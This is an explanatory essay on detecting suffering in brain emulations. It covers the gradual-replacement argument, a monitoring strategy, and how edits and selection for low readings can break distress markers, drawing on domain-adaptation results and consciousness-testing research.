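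Researchers could try to find better indicators by asking the emulation how it felt on many occasions and fitting a weight to each neuron. They would have far more weights than reports, a much worse version of the problem Wager and colleagues had with voxels. The NPS had about 10,000 voxels and 80 brain maps, or 125 weights per map. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 reports, there would be 8.6 million weights per report. Methods such as principal components regression would help, but the researchers would still have to cause or wait for a great deal of distress.

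The resulting weights would apply only to that emulation, because a neuron in one human brain has no exact counterpart in another. The weights might also become inaccurate over time. Corder and colleagues tracked 3,223 cells between sessions, and only 11% kept responding to painful stimuli for more than a week.

Whichever weights the signature used, it would predict what the emulation said about its feelings. Treating that prediction as evidence of what the emulation felt requires a reason to think that a copy that functions like the original also has similar experiences.

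### The gradual-replacement argument

The philosopher David Chalmers offered such a reason in his "dancing qualia" argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn feels. Two other philosophers later adapted the argument into a strategy for preventing suffering in digital minds.

Their version concerns systems that are functionally connected to a normal person, meaning that somebody could in principle turn the person's brain into the digital system through small replacements, without ever changing how it functions. For example, surgeons might replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then another, until only chips were left. The replacement only has to be possible under the laws of nature.

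The argument then runs as follows:

1. The digital system is functionally connected to a normally functioning person.
2. The digital system also functions normally.
3. If its experiences were very different from the person's, then a normally functioning mind could switch back and forth between very different experiences without noticing.
4. It is implausible that a normally functioning mind could fail to notice this.
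5. So, if the digital system has experiences at all, they are probably similar to the person's.

The third premise needs the most explanation. Suppose a woman is sitting comfortably in a chair, and a brain made entirely of chips would be in agony in the same situation. Somewhere in the series, comfort must change to agony. Engineers could install a switch that changes the brain just before that point into the one just after it, and back again. Flipping the switch would make the agony come and go. But the switch doesn't affect how the brain functions, so the woman would keep saying calmly that the chair was comfortable.

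Neighbouring brains in the series can differ in at most 10% of their parts. This is because a switch that replaced most of the brain might destroy one person and create another, and nobody would expect the new person to notice a change.

The agony might also build up gradually. If pain rose from 0 to 10 in ten equal steps, each step would add one point. Failing to notice a pain that switches between 4 and 5 is less absurd than failing to notice sudden agony, but it would still be strange in someone paying attention to it. Those who proposed the argument accept that it shows only that the experiences are not very different, so it can't rule out that an emulation feels slightly worse than its original would.

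People do miss large changes, for example when a flicker hides the moment part of a picture changes, but they usually see the change once they know where to look. It is much harder to believe that someone could concentrate on whether she was in agony and get it wrong every time the switch flipped.

### If computation is not enough for experience

Functionalism here means the view that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. Many philosophers reject it, so the proposers tried not to rely on it. An antimatter copy of a person would have the same organisation as the person, but surgeons could not swap its parts into a living brain, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. The argument therefore has no implications for how the copy feels, whereas functionalism implies that it feels the same as the person.

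Critics of the idea that a mind is a program point out that it would allow a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills to have a mind, as long as it ran the right program. Someone who finds this absurd may think that experience depends on the brain's biology. On that view, the woman's experience might change or disappear as chips replaced her neurons. She would still say that she was comfortable, but only because the chips moved her mouth in the same way, so nobody could detect the change from what she said.

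The proposers reply that it would then be a remarkable coincidence that we are right about our own experience. If a brain could function normally and be so badly wrong about its experience, evolution could just as easily have produced people who were always wrong. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about plausibility that a critic who thinks neurons matter may not share.

The critic could hold that software feels nothing. Every sign of suffering in an emulation would then be a false alarm, and acting on it would waste effort but hurt no one. The argument's conclusion would still hold, because it applies only to systems that have experiences. The critic could instead hold that software feels something very different from what its functions suggest. This possibility is more dangerous, because an emulation might be in agony while its markers and its own words all indicated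 comfort.

There is also a gap between a brain made of chips and a program running on an ordinary computer. To close it, one could imagine a computer taking over the chips' work a few at a time and exchanging signals by radio with the remaining neurons and chips. This would work only if the computer kept pace with them. Under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, the system might lose consciousness in the last stages even if the program were perfect. The proposers say that the theory conflicts with their argument unless one adds certain assumptions about how experience causes behaviour, and they see this conflict as a reason to doubt the theory.

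### Monitoring an emulation for suffering

Under a proposed strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent, developers would create an advanced digital system only if it was functionally connected to a normal human, since only then would anyone have access to what it felt. They would monitor it for the functional markers of suffering and prevent it from entering any state that had them. These markers include complaints, other behaviour and any brain signatures that scientists discover. Developers could protect the system from upsetting events or change how it processed them, but they could not remove its "pain centre", because the system would then no longer be functionally connected to a normal human.

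The original person must be a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairment, psychiatric illness, drugs or brain technology. These conditions exclude someone like Roger, whose brain might produce suffering in an unusual way. An emulation that met them would resemble the healthy volunteers used to develop most signatures more closely than many patients do.

Engineers would have to work out the connection from theory and tests of individual parts, because building the whole series of intermediate brains to confirm it would mean creating advanced digital systems before the strategy allowed it. An emulation that left out something important, such as neuromodulation, might fail.

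The strategy also assumes that humans never suffer without functional markers. That may be true if the markers include every relevant process in the brain, but nobody has a complete list. The NPS and PINES each fail to detect several kinds of distress, so a monitor made from existing signatures would miss a lot of suffering.

The proposers prefer a stricter version, in which an emulation may enter only states that clearly indicate an absence of suffering. This would reduce misses but raise more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks an emulation once a second with 99% specificity. If the emulation feels fine all day, the monitor will still flag about 864 of the 86,400 readings. The developers would have to keep interrupting the emulation or raise the threshold, which would bring back some of the misses.

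Monitoring becomes harder if an emulation runs faster than a brain, and by some estimates it could run up to a million times faster. At that speed, if a person took one minute to respond to an alarm, the emulation would have lived through nearly two years. Only software could intervene in time, so the developers would have to trust the markers without checking each alarm themselves. Gizmodo raises the question of whether human emulations should have the right to live in real time so that they can interact properly with everybody else. Running at normal speed would also give people a chance to hear the emulations' complaints.

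### When the markers are silent

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) offers a principle that does not require a reliable marker of distress. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's advice to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original" and to treat it accordingly. According to Live Science, he also wrote that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. On this principle, emulated versions of the mouse amygdala experiments would deserve the same safeguards as the originals.

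Sandberg writes "could" because he does not claim to know that emulations feel anything. His principle guides how to act under that uncertainty, based on what the original would probably feel in the same situation rather than on the emulation's readings.

A negative reading from a pain marker might change the probability of pain only a little. Suppose nine people in ten would be in pain in the emulation's situation. If the NPS is as accurate as it was in the breakup experiment, a negative reading lowers the probability of pain from 90% to 65%. For an emulation, that 65% is only the probability that its brain is working as a brain in pain does. If there is a 50% chance that emulations feel anything at all, the probability that this one feels pain after a negative reading is about 33%.

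A positive reading would raise the probability that the emulation feels distress only to about 48%. No reading could raise it above 50%, because a faithful emulation would have the same activity whether or not it felt anything. Better markers can show more accurately whether an emulation is in the state that accompanies pain in humans, but they can't show whether the emulation feels anything.

A one-in-three chance of severe pain would be a strong reason to change the emulation's situation, even if the monitor raised no alarm. But developers who followed the principle consistently could end up paying to care for many damaged emulations that had little hope of a cure and contributed nothing to the technology. According to BioEdge, Sandberg notes that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulated counterpart.

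Pausing an emulation would at least stop any suffering while people decided what to do. Hospitals cannot pause a patient, since even a patient under anaesthetic keeps ageing. But a pause with no planned end might wrong the emulated person in another way. MacSurfer lists perpetual hibernation among the ethical problems Sandberg considers.

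## What editing does to a distress marker

An edit can make a distress marker fail by producing patterns of activity that the unedited brain never had, or by changing how normal-looking activity relates to distress. Engineers can detect unusual patterns by comparing them with recordings from before the edit. But they would have to know how the emulation feels to detect a changed relation, and that is what the marker was supposed to measure.

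The edits described below are hypothetical, and their effects on a marker are inferred. The mathematics comes from machine learning, where engineers often train a program on one population and use it on another.

### A limit on error in a new population

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes a population by how often each possible input occurs and by a rule that gives the right answer for each input. For a distress marker, the input is a pattern of brain activity and the right answer is whether somebody with that pattern is in distress. If the pattern alone doesn't determine this, the rule gives the probability of distress.

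They prove that, for any yes-or-no test,

error in new population ≤ error in old population + difference in activity + difference in rule

The error is the share of cases the test gets wrong. The difference in activity depends on how much more often some patterns occur in one population than in the other. The difference in rule is how much the right answer for the same pattern differs, on average, between the two populations. In lecture notes on this kind of result, Tian (2024) calls the difference in activity "covariate shift" and the difference in rule "posterior drift".

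Suppose a marker misclassifies 10% of an emulation's states before an edit. The edit leaves the activity unchanged but reverses the correct classification for 30% of the states. The marker still classifies every state as it did before, so its error rate is now between 20%, if all its original errors were among the reversed states, and 40%, if none were.

Engineers can estimate the difference in activity without asking the emulation anything. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second program to tell which population a recording came from. The more often the program is right, the more the populations differ, though accuracy near chance shows only that programs of this kind can't detect much difference.

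Engineers can't estimate the difference-in-rule term this way. A second version of the bound replaces it with the lowest combined error that any single test of the kind being used could achieve across both populations. Calculating that error requires the right answers for the new population. For an edited emulation, these would have to come from reports that engineers had reason to trust, not from more recordings.

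Ben-David and colleagues expect the rule for labeling data to differ little between settings in practice. For example, when a spam filter trained on one group's email is used on another person's, the new user receives different messages but mostly agrees about which ones are spam. This assumption is much less safe for an emulation whose editors are trying to remove suffering while changing as little else as possible. A marker measures activity, so its reading could stay the same after an editor cuts a cell's outgoing connections, even though the cell's firing no longer has the same effect.

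### Three edits

A hypothetical marker works perfectly before any edit. When distress is 8 out of 10, the reading is 8, and an alarm sounds at any reading above 5.

An editor might unintentionally move the activity that accompanies distress to partly different cells. Suppose the marker covers two voxels, with weights of 1 and 0. Before the edit, a distress of 8 produces an activity of 8 in the first voxel and 0 in the second. This can be drawn as an arrow 8 units long, pointing along the first voxel's axis. The edit turns the arrow by 60° towards the second voxel. The arrow is as long as before, but the activity is now 4 in the first voxel and about 6.9 in the second, so the reading is

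(1 × 4) + (0 × 6.9) = 4

With these weights, the reading equals the arrow's length times the cosine of the angle, which is 0.5 at 60°. The alarm does not go off, even though the emulation is as distressed as before.

A forced-choice test would still work within the edited emulation, because greater distress would still give a higher reading (3 for a distress of 6, and 4 for a distress of 8). But comparing readings from before and after the edit would be misleading. If distress rose from 5 to 8, the reading would fall from 5 to 4, and the edit would appear to have helped. If the arrow turned by 90°, the reading would always be 0, and beyond 90°, worse distress would give a lower reading.

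Engineers would notice that the second voxel had become active, but they could not learn from old recordings how this affected distress. Distress might depend only on the first voxel, or on the length of the arrow. Both rules fit the unedited brain perfectly, because the second voxel was never active there. If distress depends on length, the edit has produced unusual activity without changing the rule, and the marker is wrong because it was trained on data that fit both rules.

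Another editor might cut the link between nociception and unpleasantness by removing the connections from cells that register harm to the body to cells that make the harm feel bad. Suppose researchers trained the marker on painful heat, and it mostly measures activity in the first group of cells. In the training population, unpleasantness always accompanied this activity. When the edited emulation touches a virtual hot plate, the reading is 8, but the emulation's distress is 0. Activity looks normal in the voxels that the marker covers. Operators who trusted the marker might conclude that the edit had failed and make further, riskier changes to an emulation that was already comfortable.

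An edit could also create a new route to distress. An editor who wanted to improve memory might accidentally connect memory cells to cells that produce unpleasantness, bypassing everything the marker measures. The emulation could then feel dreadful while the reading stayed at 0. The NPS could miss this distress because it excludes about 90% of the brain's volume. A marker that covers the whole brain could also miss it if the new route used cells with marker weights close to zero.

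| Edit | Distress | Reading | Unusual activity in the marker's voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | No |
| Pattern turned by 60° | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| Link to unpleasantness cut | 0 | 8 | No |
| New route to distress | 8 | 0 | No |

Monitoring the whole emulation would reveal more, because the cells beyond the cut link would be less active than before and those on the new route would be more active. But nearly every edit changes activity somewhere, so an alarm for unusual activity would also go off after harmless edits.

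### Relaxing the monitoring strategy

The Access, Monitor, Prevent strategy described earlier avoids these failures by prohibiting such edits. For example, it prohibits removing a "pain centre", because the gradual-replacement argument applies only to minds that function normally.

Suppose the emulation is touching a hot plate, and it stops complaining when its pain centre is switched off and starts again when the centre is switched back on. The pain may have stopped and started too, or only the complaints may have. The argument gives no reason to prefer either explanation, because a mind without its pain centre isn't functioning normally.

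The strategy's proposers accept that it also prohibits edits that might reduce suffering, and they suggest several ways to relax it without settling on any. One is to require a looser match between the emulation and a person, which could ignore fine detail or apply only in certain situations. They warn that too loose a standard could let a person match a chess computer, for example if only the choice of chess moves counted. They therefore want to check whether the replacement argument still works under each looser standard, and they leave open how loose the standard can be.

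The proposers suggest that a looser standard might permit an emulation with a dormant pain centre. This emulation could match a person in every situation that doesn't involve pain, so the argument might show that it feels much as the person would while reading in a comfortable chair. But the argument would not show how the emulation feels in the situations the edit was made for, such as touching a hot plate, because there the emulation and the person function differently.

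A more promising suggestion is to copy conditions that already occur in people. People with pain asymbolia still recognise painful stimuli, but the stimuli don't feel bad to them. Engineers could create an artificial version of this condition, or imitate drugs such as morphine. The proposal also discusses congenital insensitivity to pain, which leaves people prone to injury. The advantage of copying human conditions is that researchers could compare a marker with what people who have them report, and so estimate how the marker's relation to distress differs in that group.

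However, the proposed edit is meant to produce asymbolia without its odd side effects, and removing each one would make the emulation less like the patients who provided the evidence. A patient's brain may also have adapted to the condition over years, while an edit takes effect at once. And asymbolia concerns pain, so an emulation edited to have it could still feel grief or dread.

Drugs provide better evidence than rare conditions, because researchers can give a volunteer an opioid, ask about the pain, and ask again when the drug has worn off. An edit that reproduced the drug's effect on every relevant cell would make the emulation function like the volunteer on the drug, who could answer questions. The evidence would not cover an edit that went beyond the drug's effect, or one that lasted for years when volunteers had been on the drug for an hour.

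The proposers also consider shifting the whole scale of feeling, so that every experience feels better than it would to a person but the order and spacing of experiences stay the same. If the shift happened after the stage that a marker measures, a burn would produce as high a reading as before. Engineers would then need other evidence that the shift had worked.

Their last suggestion of this kind is to apply the strategy repeatedly, using each approved system as the starting point for the next. For example, they suggest increasing memory by 1% at a time, which would double it after 70 steps. Making changes one at a time could help engineers notice if two of them interacted badly. But the proposers concede that repetition weakens the evidence about how the resulting system feels, and they don't know by how much.

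### How small edits add up

Two systems' experiences may differ noticeably even if both are similar to a third's. For example, twelve edits that each turn the distress pattern by 5° in the same direction would turn it by 60° in total.

| Edits made | Total angle | Reading when distress is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 8.00 |
| 1 | 5° | 7.97 |
| 3 | 15° | 7.73 |
| 6 | 30° | 6.93 |
| 9 | 45° | 5.66 |
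| 12 | 60° | 4.00 |

The first edit lowers the reading by only 0.03, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. The twelfth lowers it by 0.59, although both edits turn the pattern by 5°. Editors who compared each version only with the previous one would find the same turn every time and might approve all twelve. They would have to compare each version with the unedited emulation to notice the accumulated change.

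The angles add up to 60° because every edit turns the pattern the same way. If each edit turned it in a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, the total would be only about 17° and the final reading would be 7.6. Edits made for unrelated reasons may therefore do less damage to a marker than a series of edits with a single aim, such as reducing pain.

Engineers have studied a similar problem in programs that stay in use while the data gradually change. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, trained a program to classify American high school portraits by gender, using labelled portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years, but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973.

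The researchers then updated the program by self-training, in which a program labels new examples itself and engineers train the next version on those labels. Training directly on the latest photographs raised accuracy only to 77%. Training on photographs from the intervening decades first, in order, raised it to 84%, because the photographs changed little at each step and most of the program's labels were still correct.

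Engineers could update a distress marker the same way after each edit, without causing any extra distress. This might work for a pattern that turned by 5° at a time. But the mathematical guarantee for self-training holds only if distressed and undistressed states each change slightly from one step to the next. Cutting the link to unpleasantness violates this condition, because states that used to be distressing suddenly aren't, although their activity in the marker's voxels is the same. The marker would still label them as distress, and training on those labels would reinforce the mistake.

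Errors can also multiply over repeated updates. Kumar and colleagues construct a worst case in which the loss, a measure of error that also penalises correct but uncertain answers, halves at first and then doubles every two updates. A loss that started at 1% would be at least 32% after twelve updates, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Real cases may be much better. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) reports an experiment that rotated pictures of handwritten digits by up to 60° and varied the number of updates along the way. As the number of updates increased, the final error fell and then rose, so updating a marker after every tiny edit may not be best.

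### Selecting for low readings

Keeping the edits that give the lowest distress readings carries the same risk as keeping those that stop the complaints. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Suppose editors make 1,000 variants of an emulation whose distress and marker reading are both 8. Most of the edits change neither. A hundred relieve the distress, and fifty only stop the marker from detecting it.

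| Effect of the edit | Variants | Distress | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 8 | 8 |
| Relief | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Marker failure | 50 | 8 | 0 |

The marker is wrong about only 5% of the variants. If the editors keep every variant with a reading below 4, they keep 150, and 50 of those are still in severe distress, so the marker is wrong about a third of the variants they plan to use. If they more cautiously require a reading below 1, they keep only the 50 variants whose marker has failed, and every emulation they run is in severe distress.

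The severity of the problem depends on how easily an edit can relieve distress or disable the marker by accident. If only 10 of the edits brought relief and 50 disabled the marker, a cut-off of 4 would leave 60 variants, 50 of them (83%) in distress. Disabling the marker may well be easier, because many changes could weaken or move the activity it measures, while relieving distress without otherwise harming the emulation might require a very specific change.

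Repeated selection could also turn the distress pattern steadily in one direction. If editors choose the variant with the lowest reading each time, they will tend to keep small turns away from the marker's weights, because these look like small improvements. The twelve turns of 5° could happen this way without anyone intending to hide distress.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from people whose brains changed when researchers used a pain decoder to control their treatment. In *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface*, Zhang, Yoshida and colleagues (2020) gave 19 healthy people strong and weak electric shocks to the hand. On the first day, they trained a decoder for each person to distinguish strong shocks from weak ones using activity in the insula. On the second day, a computer used the decoder to learn which of two stimulators hurt less, so that it could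 choose that one more often. The participants knew this, and most tried to make their pain easier to detect, for example by concentrating on it.

The system gave strong shocks on 43% of trials instead of 50%, a small improvement. But the decoder's accuracy fell from 65% to 56%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Activity in part of the left insula became less informative about pain, while part of the anterior cingulate cortex became more informative. Zhang and colleagues think paying attention to the pain activated the brain's own system for controlling it.

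The experiment did not select among different brains, and the participants were trying to help the decoder work rather than defeat it. Familiarity with the shocks may also have contributed, since the session with the control system always came second. Still, the experiment suggests that a decoder can become less accurate when people know that it affects what happens to them. An emulation that knew about its monitor might change in a similar way, even without further edits.

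### Extending a test to unfamiliar minds

Consciousness researchers have a similar problem, because they want tests for subjects that can't confirm the results, such as patients, infants, animals and machines. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) point out that a test's specificity depends on the population being tested. For example, doctors can ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and look for the brain activity that healthy people produce when they imagine it. A patient who follows this command is probably conscious, but an AI system that follows commands may not be.

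They therefore reject the idea that a test accepted for one population automatically applies to another. They also see problems with relying on a theory of consciousness. Researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and most describe healthy adults, so it is unclear what they imply about very different systems. Researchers would also need tests of consciousness to find out which theory was right.

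Bayne and colleagues propose extending tests step by step. Researchers start with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and find out which tests agree with the reports and with each other. They then apply these tests to populations that differ somewhat from healthy adults, such as sedated people, infants or patients with brain injuries. If two tests that used to agree now disagree, researchers lower their confidence in one or both before testing populations that differ more. Bayne and colleagues model this approach on the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by whether they roughly matched how hot things felt, and later used thermometers to correct those feelings.

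For emulations, this would mean starting with living people, then faithful copies, then copies with edits that imitate a familiar drug, and only then unfamiliar edits. This order is sensible, but it requires a way to decide which emulations are similar to each other.

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, Brown, Paul and Birch object to the original proposal by asking whether a language model is closer to us than an octopus because it uses language, or further away because it lacks a biological brain. They would include many kinds of animals from the first stage of extending the tests, because researchers can apply many different tests to them and see which results occur together.

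In *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) reply that they never meant to leave animals until last and did not claim to know how to rank every population. But they maintain that healthy adults must come first. For example, researchers learned to associate rapid eye movements during sleep with conscious experience only because people could describe their dreams.

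The question of distance is even harder for edited emulations. Cutting the link to unpleasantness might leave an emulation's wiring almost identical to the original's, yet a pain marker could then give completely wrong readings. Extensively rewiring the visual system would move the emulation further from the original in wiring, but the marker might still work perfectly well. Engineers need a measure of distance that reflects the changes relevant to distress, and they don't yet know which changes those are.

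The step-by-step approach also assumes that consciousness has a common underlying nature, so that its signs usually occur together. If distress has one too, the approach might also work for distress. But an edit can separate signs that always occurred together in people. If an edited emulation screams while its pain marker stays low, researchers have to judge which sign is misleading, based on how reliable each was in the most similar population they have tested.

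Negro and Mudrik, in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*, emphasise that tests for consciousness can only raise or lower the probability that a system is conscious. The tests are meant to show whether a system is conscious, not what it is experiencing, so even a reliable one would not reveal whether an edited emulation was content or in agony.

### Checking a marker after an edit

The most direct way to check the marker is to ask the edited emulation how it feels and refit the marker's weights to its answers. This assumes the edit has not affected the emulation's ability to recognise and report its feelings. Engineers could test part of that ability without causing distress, for example by asking the emulation to rate the brightness of lights, but it might rate lights accurately and still be wrong about its feelings.

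Recalibration also needs data from a range of feelings, including bad ones, so even ten painful trials after each of twelve edits would add up to 120. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to combine a small set of answers from a new population with a large set from the old one. The more the populations differ, the more weight the new answers should get. But the method can't make up for untrustworthy answers, and recalibration can't recover information that is no longer there. When Zhang and colleagues trained new decoders on scans from the second day, the new decoders were also only 56% accurate.

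Positive and negative controls like those in the pain task force's criteria, such as a flashing light and a harmless movement, could reveal simpler faults while causing little or no distress. But they can detect only faults that also show up in harmless situations, and the cut link doesn't. The emulation would pass both controls, and the marker would still give a false alarm at the first burn.

Engineers could try a positive control that caused mild distress in the unedited emulation, such as a brief sting. If the marker stayed low when they repeated the sting after an edit, the edit might have removed the distress or disabled the marker, and they could not tell which from the control alone. A stronger sting would cause more distress and still leave both explanations possible.

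Causal tests can provide some of the missing evidence. Engineers could silence the cells that a marker measures, as Corder and colleagues did in mice, and see whether an edited emulation became less willing to give something up to avoid a stimulus. Negro and Mudrik describe a related test in which animals decide whether food is worth touching a hot dispenser. If silencing the cells made no difference, as one would expect if the edit had cut their link to unpleasantness, the marker would probably no longer measure distress.

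This test works only if the edit has left the connection between distress and choice intact. An emulation that had lost the drive to avoid things might suffer without trying to escape. Silencing cells is also kinder than activating them, because if the cells produce distress, silencing them should bring relief, while activating them could cause intense suffering with no injury to reveal it. But a silencing test is informative only if the emulation might already be in distress when the test begins, so it also carries a risk of suffering.

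Engineers could also undo an edit and ask the emulation what the edited state had been like, a check that is rarely possible with patients. Negro and Mudrik describe a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Susan Schneider, in which surgeons replace part of someone's brain with a chip and the person reports whether any experience is missing. Undoing the edit would avoid relying on speech from the edited brain.

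Engineers could reverse the edit and ask the emulation how it had felt, but they would have to keep the memories it had formed since the edit. Restoring a copy saved before the edit would not work, because that copy would remember nothing of the edited state. Even with its memories, the emulation might not have stored how it felt. It might also find the memory of touching a hot plate horrible now, although the experience had not bothered it at the time. Engineers could test its recall by giving it a mild sting while it was unedited and asking about it later, but they would have to assume that the edited brain stored feelings in the same way. Asking need not cause much distress, but it comes too late to prevent any that the emulation has already felt.

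Combining several markers helps if they fail for different reasons. Bayne and colleagues recommend comparing tests of consciousness with one another because independent tests are less likely to share the same errors. If three distress markers each miss 20% of cases, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of cases. But if a single edit affects all three, for instance by moving the activity they have in common, they could all miss the same 20%. Flagging distress whenever any marker is high also produces more false alarms. If three independent markers each have a 10% false alarm rate, the combined rate is 27%.

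Editors can combine markers without causing extra distress if they only record what the emulation is already doing. They could also leave one marker out of the selection process and use it only to check the variants they have chosen. If the other readings fell but this one did not, they would have reason to suspect that they had selected variants in which the other markers no longer track distress. They could run this check only a few times, because if they kept discarding variants until the reserved marker was also low, they would be selecting on that marker too.
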